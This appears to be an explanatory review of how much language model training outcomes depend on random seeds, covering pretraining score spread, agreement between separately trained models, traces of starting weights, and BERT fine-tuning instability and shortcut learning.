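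Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, 3 on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, and 1 to 3 on similar tests. They varied more when the model had to write out its answer, by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both test whether a model can find facts in a document. The spread was about the same with the data order fixed, so different starting weights were enough to cause it.

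Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times on 21 billion tokens, each time with a different seed for the starting weights and data order. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across ten tests. These scores vary less than final scores would, because each is also averaged over checkpoints from the second half of training. The tests fall into four equally weighted categories, so LAMBADA, the only test in its category, counts for a quarter of the average.

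| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Seeds | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14M to 410M, five sizes | 300B | 21,000 to 730 | 10 per size | Scores close at each size, except for 2 bad runs at 410M; κ about 0.5 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3B | 100B | 77 | 8 | Up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ, 9 on FDA |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3B | 21B | 7 | 3 | 0.5 points on the average, 0.3 to 2.0 on single tests |
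| Madaan and colleagues | 7B | 210B | 30 | 10 | None quoted by van der Wal and colleagues |

The last column can't reliably be read as a trend because the studies used different data, tests and ways of summarising scores. The 3-billion-parameter runs also saw only 7 tokens per parameter, compared with hundreds or thousands in PolyPythias.

### Real differences and noisy tests

Two models with exactly the same skill can still get different scores, because a test is only a sample of possible questions. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on a fraction d of the questions, and that each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model. On a test with n questions, the gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of

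√(d/n)

If d is 8%, as in the earlier example of two models that each score 85%, the gap is typically 2.8 points on a 100-question test, 0.9 points on a 1,000-question test and 0.3 points on a 10,000-question test. The gap shrinks because the disagreements cancel out more completely on a longer test. The models are no more alike, since exactly one of them is right on 800 of the 10,000 questions, which is still 8%.

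This explains how scores can match so closely when κ is only 0.5. Even if d were as high as 37.5%, the typical gap on 10,000 questions would be only 0.6 points. We'd therefore expect equally skilled models to get close scores on a long test even if they disagree on many questions.

The 3-billion-parameter runs show how having fewer questions in a test makes scores vary more. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, has about 10,000 questions, and the three seeds scored 47.4, 47.0 and 47.7. COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects, has only 100 questions, and the seeds scored 73.3, 71.7 and 72.8. When Yamaguchi and colleagues compared pairs of runs checkpoint by checkpoint, the gap between the two runs' scores also fluctuated more on COPA over the course of training, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.3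 on HellaSwag.

Scores can vary between seeds even on a large test such as BLiMP, which measures grammatical judgement. The three seeds scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 overall, but on questions about words such as "any" and "ever", which are only grammatical in certain contexts, one seed scored 58.5 and the other two about 66. BLiMP scores also shift during training, so comparing models at a single checkpoint can be misleading. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two training methods in 12 settings. In half of them, the method that scored higher on BLiMP at the last checkpoint did not have the higher average over the second half of training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that scores on gender bias tests also varied a lot between seeds. They blamed small or badly written tests and did not conclude that some models were truly more biased.

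If some seeds produce better models, the same runs should do well on several tests. Van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on each of their four usable tests to have a variance of 1 across the seeds of each model size, then averaged the four. The variance of this average would be about 0.25 if the scores were independent across tests, and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It was actually 0.65, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.58 for the four smaller sizes, and 0.98 for the largest, where the two bad runs dominate. Some seeds therefore produced better models overall, even among the healthy runs.

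By contrast, the same check on the three 3-billion-parameter runs shows no sign that any seed was consistently better across the ten tests. If scores on the tests varied independently of one another, the overall average would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points across seeds, and the actual figure is about 0.25. However, a modest difference could easily go undetected with only three runs.

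### A bigger change at the start

The starting point can still matter when seed variance is low, because a new seed only draws new initial weights from the same distribution. Yamaguchi and colleagues made a larger change by training models for 500 steps on artificial sequences before pretraining them on text. In one version, the sequences were interleaved pairs of brackets, which the model had to learn to match.

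For the 3-billion-parameter model, the bracket sequences raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with the three seeds, more than three times the gap between the best and worst seeds without them. The gain persisted with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, it was 1.2 points on one text mixture and 1.6 on another, even though the extra phase had used only about 1% of the training compute. Spending the same 500 steps on ordinary text made almost no difference. Sequences from a different task, deleting repeated tokens, lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points over the second half of training.

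The gain was not clearly smaller in larger models. It averaged 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. At 7 billion it averaged 0.6 points but was 1.0 at the end of the run. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the 7-billion-parameter model had seen fewer tokens per parameter.

This shows that a brief early intervention can still affect a model much later, which is one of the eight properties that Hebbar and Hubinger grouped under path dependence. But the bracket phase may simply have sped up learning, so the result does not show that the models would have ended up different. On one mixture, the model that began with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model took 84 billion to reach 62.0.

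### What a predictable loss shows

Developers can often forecast a large model's loss by training several small models, fitting a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extending it. The accuracy of these forecasts is indirect evidence of how much the seed matters in runs that are too expensive to repeat. If changing the seed typically moved a large model's final loss by 5%, even a perfect curve would typically miss a single run's loss by about 5%. So if forecasts regularly come within 1%, the seed's effect on the loss is probably no larger than that. Van der Wal and colleagues found that scaling laws seemed to hold across seeds in their small models.

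Even a small gap in loss can represent a lot of training, because the loss of language models falls slowly with scale. A 1% gap between two runs is equivalent to a 10 to 22% difference in scale.

Loss is also predictable over the course of training. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) increased model size and training length together, then rescaled each loss curve so that its final compute and final loss both equalled 1. The rescaled curves for different sizes were almost identical. When the learning rate decreased over training, the remaining differences between sizes were smaller than the variation in loss between seeds.

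This is good evidence that well-tuned runs of different sizes improve in the same way. It is less informative about their final losses, because the rescaling makes every curve finish at the same point, so two runs with different final losses could still match perfectly. The curves also stop matching when developers choose poor settings for the larger models, so the result applies to training that goes well and doesn't measure the chance that a run will fail.

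The biggest limitation is that loss is an average over all text, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things. Allen-Zhu gives the example of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Mamba often has a lower loss early in training because it memorises quickly, but it does poorly on complex reasoning. Runs of a single recipe should differ less than models with different architectures do, but a developer can still infer very little from an accurate loss forecast about which answers the next run will give.

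### Is there a fall with size?

The evidence suggests that repeated runs reach similar losses, but it doesn't establish whether the spread shrinks with scale. The three 3-billion-parameter runs had losses of 3.150, 3.101 and 3.113 nats per token on a test of recalling lists of nouns, a range of about 1.6%. The test text is unusual, and there are no matching runs at other model sizes. Scaling-law forecasts suggest that the spread stays low in larger models, but they can't show whether it is lower than in small ones.

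PolyPythias has the repeated runs needed to test whether test scores vary less between runs as models grow, up to 410 million parameters, but the variances that van der Wal and colleagues report can't be used for this because they rescaled the scores separately at each model size. Rescaling removes any difference in spread between sizes, so the variances reflect only how consistently the same seeds score better across tests.

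LAMBADA scores varied by up to 4 points among Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-parameter models, but by only 1.3 points among the 3-billion-parameter models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained. Most of this threefold difference could be unrelated to model size. The gap between the best and worst scores is usually wider among eight runs, as in Allen-Zhu's study, than among three, as in Yamaguchi's. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.85 standard deviations with eight runs and 1.69 with three. That would make the standard deviations about 1.4 and 0.8 points, which is less than a twofold difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues also averaged over several checkpoints, which would reduce the spread at any size.

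Allen-Zhu offers another hint that larger runs are more informative. One change to the transformer design had an effect too small to distinguish from seed noise in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Its benefit was clear in preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The noise may have fallen or the benefit may have grown, and the larger runs increased both model size and data.

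Agreement on individual answers gives no support for a fall either. Van der Wal and colleagues describe κ as settling near 0.5 and report no rise with model size. (KL divergence is a more sensitive way to look for one.)

The timing of learning was, if anything, less consistent at the largest model size. At 160 million parameters, all the seeds moved from the first training state to the second at about step 2,000. At 410 million, the average was step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even without the two bad runs. That standard deviation may overstate the variation, because the two bad runs still helped define the states, but if path dependence fell steadily with model size, the variation would have shrunk.

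## Do separately pretrained models make the same predictions, and do larger ones agree more?

Separately pretrained models make similar but not identical predictions. Among models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, the larger ones agree more by the end of training. Models agree well on common words but poorly on rare ones, where the predictions of two trained models can differ more than those of two untrained ones. It is less clear whether larger models agree more than we would expect from their lower loss. Separately trained models also become similar internally in some respects, although a trained model can still carry a faint trace of its random starting weights.

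### Agreement rises, falls and rises again

Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of the average KL divergence between seeds. It is zero if all runs give identical probabilities and becomes more negative as their probabilities diverge. They measured it at all five PolyPythias sizes, from the untrained models to step 128,000, and found that it went through four phases.

| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
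|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Almost nothing |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | How common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | How to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | How to use context better, including by copying patterns from earlier in the text |

Little changes in the first 16 steps, possibly because training starts with a very low learning rate. The runs' predictions then quickly become more alike as they all learn the same word frequencies. In the third phase, their predictions can diverge while their losses keep falling, because runs can improve by learning different things about context. One run might first learn which words follow "because", and another how to close a quotation.

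The runs stop separating at about the time they get better at using distant context. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the use of distant context by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token from the previous 400 tokens and from only the previous 50. Other researchers have linked such improvements to induction heads, which are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Dr Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Dr".

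Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training. This is plausible, since every run can learn to copy, but the only evidence is that induction heads form at the same time as training stabilises. They also caution that the learning rate is still warming up during the early phases, which could distort the pattern.

Model size matters most in the last phase. Larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest hardly reconverge at all and end training about as far apart as they began. The phases also appeared when the researchers gave the models pairs of sentences from BLiMP, the grammar test, and compared how they divided their probability between the correct sentence and the incorrect one. A set of BERT models trained from different seeds showed the last two phases as well. (The earliest trained checkpoint available for those models was step 20,000, too late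 to show the first two.)

### How far apart are two seeds?

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* gives a sense of how big these differences are. It estimates the divergence between models from the probabilities they assign to 10,000 passages of text, and reports it in bits per byte. One bit is 0.69 nats, and a byte is about one character of English. These are some of its results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model:

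| Comparison | Divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| The same run at steps 100,000 and 101,000 | 0.023 |
| The same run at steps 10,000 and 11,000 | 0.069 |
| Two healthy seeds at the end of training | 0.12 |
| The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models | 0.28 |
| The 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models | 1.7 |

Changing the seed changes this model's predictions less than roughly doubling its size does, but about five times as much as training it for another thousand steps late in the run. The study estimates the lowest possible loss at about 0.71 bits per byte, and the difference between the predictions of models trained with two different seeds is about a sixth of that.

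If a token is about four bytes, 0.12 bits per byte is about a third of a nat per token. Two seeds of the 410-million-parameter model therefore differ, on average, by slightly more than the two models in the earlier tea and coffee example, where the divergence was 0.23 nats in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The two runs' predictions are almost identical on some tokens and far apart on others.

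### Common words and rare words

The gap between common and rare tokens opened in the divergence phase, when agreement on rare tokens fell sharply while agreement on common tokens stayed fairly high. Agreement on rare tokens never returned to its level at step 0.

Two untrained models agree because they haven't learned anything, and they have to lose that agreement to learn at all, so ending below the starting level is less bad than it sounds. Still, the result shows that the runs learned to predict rare tokens in different ways, and that 300 billion tokens of training did not restore their agreement.

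Seeds also agreed more on function words, such as "the", "she" and "must", than on content words, which are mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives. At 410 million parameters, agreement on even common kinds of noun was no better at the end of training than at step 0, and sometimes worse. Agreement was better on verbs, especially simple forms such as the past tense. Function words also tend to be common, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size together, and it supported the same conclusions.

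This may help explain why κ, the chance-corrected agreement on test answers, stayed near 0.5 at every size while KL divergence improved with size. Much of ordinary text is function words and word endings, which are easy to agree on, but the answer to a science question usually depends on a content word. κ is also unaffected by any change in probability that leaves a model's first choice the same.

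Even the rare tokens here are common compared with the situations that matter most for safety. A kind of context that occurs once in ten million tokens would have about a 0.05% chance of appearing even once in the 4,662 tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues sampled. Agreement is lower on rare tokens than on common ones, and nobody has measured how much further it falls in contexts that rare.

### How solid is the size trend?

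The sample and the number of runs are both small. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each size (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) to save computation. Seed 3 at 410 million parameters, the largest size, is one of the two runs with loss spikes, but they don't mention this. Five seeds make ten pairs, and seed 3 is in four of them, so it affects 40% of the comparisons at that size.

This problem probably makes the trend look weaker than it is. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* left out both bad runs. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of them, which should make the largest models appear to agree less, yet they still found that larger models agreed more. But a developer who can afford only one run can't leave out a bad one, so the average with seed 3 included is arguably closer to what matters in practice.

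The learning rate is harder to rule out as an explanation. The three smallest models shared a learning rate schedule and the two larger ones did not use it, so some of the extra agreement might come from a lower learning rate rather than more parameters. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the three smallest models still differed in how well their seeds agreed. That is good evidence that size has some effect, but it covers only models with 14 to 70 million parameters.

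The study of KL divergence used roughly 500 times as many tokens, so its figure for two seeds at 410 million parameters is more precise. But it compared seeds only at that size, so it can't confirm that agreement rises with size. The evidence for that trend comes from a single family of models, all tiny by current standards.

### More agreement or just a lower loss?

Larger models have lower losses, and runs whose predictions are close to the true distribution must be close to each other, so some increase in agreement is inevitable. To see whether agreement increases by more than this, we can split the excess loss into an error that all runs share and an error that differs between them, as with the squared error earlier.

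Let p be the true distribution of the next token and q the prediction of one run. Average the log-probabilities over all runs, turn them back into probabilities, and divide by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one. Call the result q̄. Then

average of KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + average of KL(q̄ ‖ q)

The left side is the average excess loss of a single run. The first term on the right is the shared error, and the second is the scatter between runs. The identity follows from the definition of q̄, which makes the average of ln q over the runs equal to ln q̄ + ln Z for every token. Substituting this into the left side gives KL(p ‖ q̄) − ln Z, and substituting it into the scatter gives −ln Z.

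When the runs make similar predictions, the average divergence between two of them is about twice the scatter. A divergence of 0.12 bits per byte between seeds therefore implies a scatter of about 0.06, so combining the predictions of very many 410-million-parameter runs in this way should cut the loss by about 0.06 bits per byte. The rest of the excess loss is error that the runs share.

Suppose a small model has an excess loss of 0.4 nats, half of it shared error and half scatter, and a larger model has an excess loss of 0.2 nats. If the larger model's scatter is 0.1 nats, it has fallen in proportion to the loss, and the runs agree as much as we would expect from the lower loss alone. If the scatter is 0.05, they agree more than that. If it is 0.15, they agree less, though still more than the small models did.

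A good test would compare models of different sizes at the same loss, by stopping the larger models early. Fehlauer and colleagues compared them at the same step, so their trend doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of lower loss. Their results do show that loss alone doesn't determine agreement, since the smallest models' loss fell far during training but their agreement ended about where it started.

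Another of their findings suggests that lower loss could explain much of the trend. They sorted tokens by surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the finished model gave to the token that came next. Runs with different seeds agreed strongly on tokens with very low surprisal. Above about 1 bit (a probability of one half), agreement was roughly constant. A larger model predicts more tokens with low surprisal, so average agreement between its runs would rise even if they agreed no better on the difficult tokens. This evidence doesn't show that larger models tend to agree more for any reason beyond better prediction.

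### Do the models become alike inside?

Two models could make the same predictions in different ways. To compare how they work internally, researchers give both models the same inputs and record their representations, the lists of numbers that their layers produce. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even when one handles images and the other text. They argue that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

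*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Many common similarity scores rise with the width of the representations, even when the representations are unrelated. If the width d is well below the number of test inputs n, unrelated models score roughly d/n instead of zero.

Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has far more chances of a high score by luck.

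Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs. They paired each input's representation in one model with the representation of a random input in the other, which destroys any real relationship. They then recalculated the score, repeating this many times to see what scores chance can produce at a given width. When the reported score was the best over many pairs of layers, they also took the best score over those pairs in each shuffle.

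After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. For each input, a neighbour measure lists the k inputs with the most similar representations in each model and counts how many are on both lists. With n inputs, two unrelated models share k/(n − 1) of these neighbours on average, whatever their width, which is 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs. Image and text models shared significantly more neighbours than expected by chance, but they did not agree on how far away those neighbours were.

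These comparisons were between different kinds of model, not between runs with different seeds. If an image model and a language model both place "dog" near "wolf", two runs of one recipe very probably do too. But it doesn't follow that runs agree more as models grow. Agreement about neighbours is also a weak form of similarity, since two models could share it and still assign very different probabilities to the next word.

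### Telling runs apart

If two training runs produced interchangeable models, nobody could tell which model had written a text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested this by training three 1-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The models had similar test scores, within a point of each other on HellaSwag. Each model then continued web pages from their first 50 characters, and a classifier learned to identify which model had written each continuation.

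The classifier was right on 46.1% of new texts, when guessing would give 33.3%. A much simpler classifier that only counted tokens did nearly as well, at 44.5%, so most of the difference between the runs was in how often they used particular words. The first classifier scored 55.6% on models of three different sizes trained on the same data, and 85.0% on six models from different developers, where guessing would give 16.7%.

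The classifier's accuracy on a single text is low, at 46.1%, but small differences in how the models write become obvious over many texts. If the classifier's mistakes are independent and split evenly between the other two models, a vote over 100 texts from one model would identify that model about 98% of the time.

Both the starting weights and the data order contributed to the differences. When only the starting weights changed, the classifier told the models apart with 39.9% accuracy. Changing only the data order affected word frequencies more than changing only the starting weights did. When Suzuki and colleagues trained models on a trillion tokens, the classifier's accuracy fell steadily from the 10-billion-token checkpoint to the end of training. This fits the slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw in models less than half the size.

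### A trace of the starting weights

A classifier can tell the runs apart without revealing anything about their starting weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a direct link between a trained model and its own starting weights. It began with the observation that an untrained language model, given thousands of random inputs, chooses some tokens far more often than others, and that the seed determines which ones.

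*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Many layers apply a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently, which shifts the representations of all inputs in a common direction. The attention layers, which mix information from different positions in the text, strengthen this effect by averaging out the differences between inputs. By the last layer, unrelated inputs have similar representations, and the model favours the tokens that best match the common direction.

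Training almost entirely overwrites these preferences. Tong and colleagues fed random sequences to an untrained model and to later versions of it, then compared how each model ranked the sequences by how strongly it favoured a given token. The correlation between the rankings (Kendall's τ) was only about 0.006, which means that the untrained model and a later version put a random pair of sequences in the same order about 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

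Even a correlation of 0.006 is detectable with enough data. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.0067, positive or negative, for any one output, which would hide the effect. Averaging over 50 outputs reduces this noise to about 0.0009 if the outputs are independent, and 0.006 is then easy to distinguish from chance.

The published test uses the model's last internal layer, where the trace of the starting weights is easier to detect. Li and colleagues tested four small models trained on the same text in the same order, about 10 billion tokens, but from different starting weights. Each model matched its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.003. None matched another model's at the threshold of 0.01, although one comparison had a p-value of 0.035 on one of the two statistical tests.

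This tiny trace is compatible with the evidence that models converge. The researchers found it by feeding the models random inputs, and training puts little pressure on models to change how they respond to those. Convergence shows up on real text and images, where the loss penalises every model for the same mistakes. Neighbour measures also ignore many differences between models, such as which units in a layer carry which information.

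A model's weights can change a great deal without much effect on its predictions. Late in the training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the squared distance its weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the divergence in its predictions grew only as the number of steps to the power of 0.15. Over a period ten times as long, the squared distance would grow about 13-fold and the divergence by only 40%. Two models could therefore behave alike even if their weights still reflected different training histories.

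A trained model can retain almost no trace of its starting weights and still differ greatly from models trained in other runs, because an early difference can change the course of training. On random inputs, two trained models might each have a correlation of 0.006 with their own starting points and still disagree with each other about nearly everything.

Nobody has shown how a seed's trace changes with scale. Li and colleagues found stronger initial preferences in a larger untrained model. With one seed, the favourite token ranked first for 10.2% of random inputs in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.75% in a small model of the same design. But their tests of whether a seed's trace survives pretraining used only 12-layer models. Their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models matched fine-tuned models to the pretrained model they came from, which is much easier than matching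 a model to its random starting weights.

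## Why has fine-tuning been so much less stable than pretraining?

Fine-tuning's reputation for instability comes from experiments on BERT between about 2019 and 2021, which had two separate problems. Some runs failed to learn their task at all, mainly because the standard recipe took too few training steps and made the early ones too large, and better settings fixed most of these failures. Other runs learned the task equally well but picked up different rules, so they gave different answers to unusual questions. Changing the settings does little to prevent this, because the different rules all fit the training data. When researchers repeated pretraining and fine-tuning at several model sizes, larger models depended less on the pretraining seed and more on the fine-tuning seed, and the two changes nearly cancelled.

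Google published BERT in 2018. BERT-base has 12 layers, while BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. To use BERT for a task such as judging whether a film review is positive, a developer adds a small output layer with random weights and trains the whole network on labelled examples. Most early experiments started from the same published weights, so a new random seed changed little more than the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples.

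### One model fine-tuned 2,100 times

For *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large a total of 2,100 times across four tasks. They used separate random seeds for the output layer's initial weights and the data order, and tried every combination of 25 seeds for each on the three smaller tasks and 15 for each on the largest. The output layer had only 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the model.

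The task in MRPC is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, in RTE whether one sentence implies another, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST whether a film review is positive. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores over all runs, then the average standard deviation among runs that shared an output layer or a data order. A perfect score is 1 on every task.

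| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same output layer | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

Fixing one source of randomness barely made fine-tuning more stable. On MRPC, runs that shared an initial output layer had about 10% less variance in their results, and runs that shared a data order had about 6% less. Most of the remaining variance came from the particular pairing of output layer and data order, so an output layer that worked well with one data order could fail with another. A process that amplifies tiny disturbances would produce this pattern, and Kwok and colleagues saw such amplification early in the training of other networks.

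Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others. One output-layer seed ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. On each of the four tasks, they compared the best and worst output-layer seeds, and did the same for data-order seeds. All eight differences were significant at the 5% level. But the best and worst of 25 seeds will look different even if all the seeds are equally good. If we divide the threshold by the 300 possible pairs of seeds, only two of the eight differences remain significant: output layers on MRPC and data orders on SST.

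On the three small tasks, part of the spread in scores came from runs that did about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. On MRPC and RTE, the scores fell into two clusters, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that didn't. These failures were easy to spot early. On CoLA, for example, a developer could have stopped the failing runs halfway through the first of three passes over the data. By contrast, the final scores of the PolyPythias runs could be predicted only near the end of training.

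### Why some runs fail

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, counted a run as failed if it did no better than always giving the most common answer. The failed runs they examined had not learned even their training examples, since their training loss stayed near 0.69 nats, no better than guessing between two answers.

Earlier researchers had blamed failed fine-tuning runs on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a network has already learned. Mosbach and colleagues found forgetting in both successful and failed runs, often in only about the top 10 of the 24 layers, but it was much worse in the failed runs. They argue that the failure caused the forgetting, because a run that learned nothing new can't have replaced old knowledge with new knowledge.

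Fine-tuning runs on small datasets failed mostly because they had too few training steps, not because they had too few examples, as other researchers had thought. With the standard three passes and batches of 16 examples, fine-tuning on RTE takes only about 470 steps. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples each, which allows about 190 steps, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full datasets would have taken, only one of 75 runs failed, and results varied between runs almost as little as with the full data.

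In a failed run, very little of the training signal reached the lower layers. Training passes an error signal backwards from the output to work out how to change each layer, and each layer multiplies that signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, only about 0.5% of the signal remains after 24 layers. Researchers call this a vanishing gradient. In the failed run that Mosbach and colleagues plotted, the top layers changed a great deal while the lower layers barely changed. The successful run also had small gradients at first, but they began to grow after about 70 steps and by the end were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run.

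Part of the cause was a missing correction in Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each step. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero and the second takes much longer to catch up, which makes the early steps too large. The usual correction multiplies the size of step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

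Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. BERT's original recipe left the correction out, so its tenth step was more than six times as large as it would have been with the correction. The recipe raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, but on RTE that lasted only about 47 steps.

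The remedy was to restore the correction, keep the learning rate low and make 20 passes over the data instead of three. Mosbach and colleagues compared the two recipes with 25 seeds each, scoring them out of 100:

| Task | Standard deviation, original recipe | Standard deviation, revised recipe | Average score, original recipe | Average score, revised recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 4.5 | 2.7 | 50.9 | 67.3 |
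| MRPC | 3.9 | 0.8 | 84.0 | 90.3 |
| CoLA | 25.6 | 1.8 | 45.6 | 62.1 |

The improvement on RTE was larger than the standard deviations indicate. A model can score 53% on RTE by always giving the most common answer, and the original runs averaged 50.9%, so many of them must have failed. Failed runs get similar scores, which lowers the standard deviation and makes the original recipe look more stable than it was. The extra passes did not reduce accuracy, even when the training loss fell to 0.00001.

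### How much of the spread is real?

Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base, so the larger model was less stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured the difference by fine-tuning each model 1,000 times on MRPC.

Some of the spread in scores is luck, as it was for the pretrained models. Jordan estimated this part by treating each question as a biased coin flip. If a fraction εᵢ of runs get question i wrong, and mistakes on different questions are independent, the variance of the score on n questions is

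(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Variance above this amount comes from real differences in quality between runs. For BERT-base, removing the variance due to luck cut the standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21, so its runs were almost equally good. For BERT-large, the standard deviation only fell from 2.24 points to 2.08, which leaves about 100 times as much real variance as in BERT-base. Mosbach and colleagues' results suggest that a poor recipe for the larger model caused much of this difference, which weakens the evidence that path dependence rises steeply with size.

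The same calculation suggests that some of the spread left on RTE after the remedy was luck. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining standard deviation of 2.7 points to runs that fit the training data equally well but generalise differently, but their test had only 278 questions. If exactly one of two typical runs is right on a fifth of the questions, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 1.9 points and account for about half of the remaining variance.

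Jordan also found larger real differences when the test data was unlike the training data. Among 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.26 points on sketches. The cause is unknown. The gap can be far larger in fine-tuned language models.

### Equal scores, different rules

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

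On ordinary MNLI questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. With that much disagreement across 9,815 questions, chance alone could give their scores a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points. The best and worst of 100 equally good copies would then differ by about 0.9 points, close to the actual gap of 1.2. These scores are therefore almost no evidence that the copies differed in quality.

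McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a second test, called HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. It often works on MNLI, but "The pilot thanked the nurse" does not imply "The nurse thanked the pilot". A copy that always used the shortcut would score zero on pairs like this, while guessing would give 50%. These are the results for the five kinds of pair on which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer:

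| What the pair tests | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Lists joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Hubinger apparently had these models in mind when he cited BERT fine-tunings as a counterexample to low path dependence. But the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and all of them did very badly on passive sentences. Unusual inputs can therefore reveal mistakes that every run makes as well as differences between runs.

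McCoy and colleagues think the training loss has many low points that a run is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where it ends up. A copy that uses grammar and a copy that uses the shortcut can both do well on MNLI, because sentence pairs on which the two rules give different answers are too rare to affect the score much.

This is why the remedies for failed runs would probably not have helped, although the experiment did not test them. More steps and a gentler start help a run reach a low training loss, but all 100 copies had already learned the task equally well. They were also copies of BERT-base, which did not suffer from the failures seen in BERT-large. Three passes over 400,000 examples gave them far more training than the few hundred steps available on RTE. Training until the loss is almost zero could even preserve a shortcut, because by then little error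 remains to correct it. McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences for some rules over others, or adding training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

The copies' weights also seem to have formed distinct clusters, like those that Hebbar and Hubinger describe. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that did better on the word-overlap pairs lay in a different low-loss region from those that failed badly. The copies' scores varied more continuously. Across all five kinds of pair, they ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard deviation would have been about 25 points if every copy had scored at one extreme or the other, with the same average.

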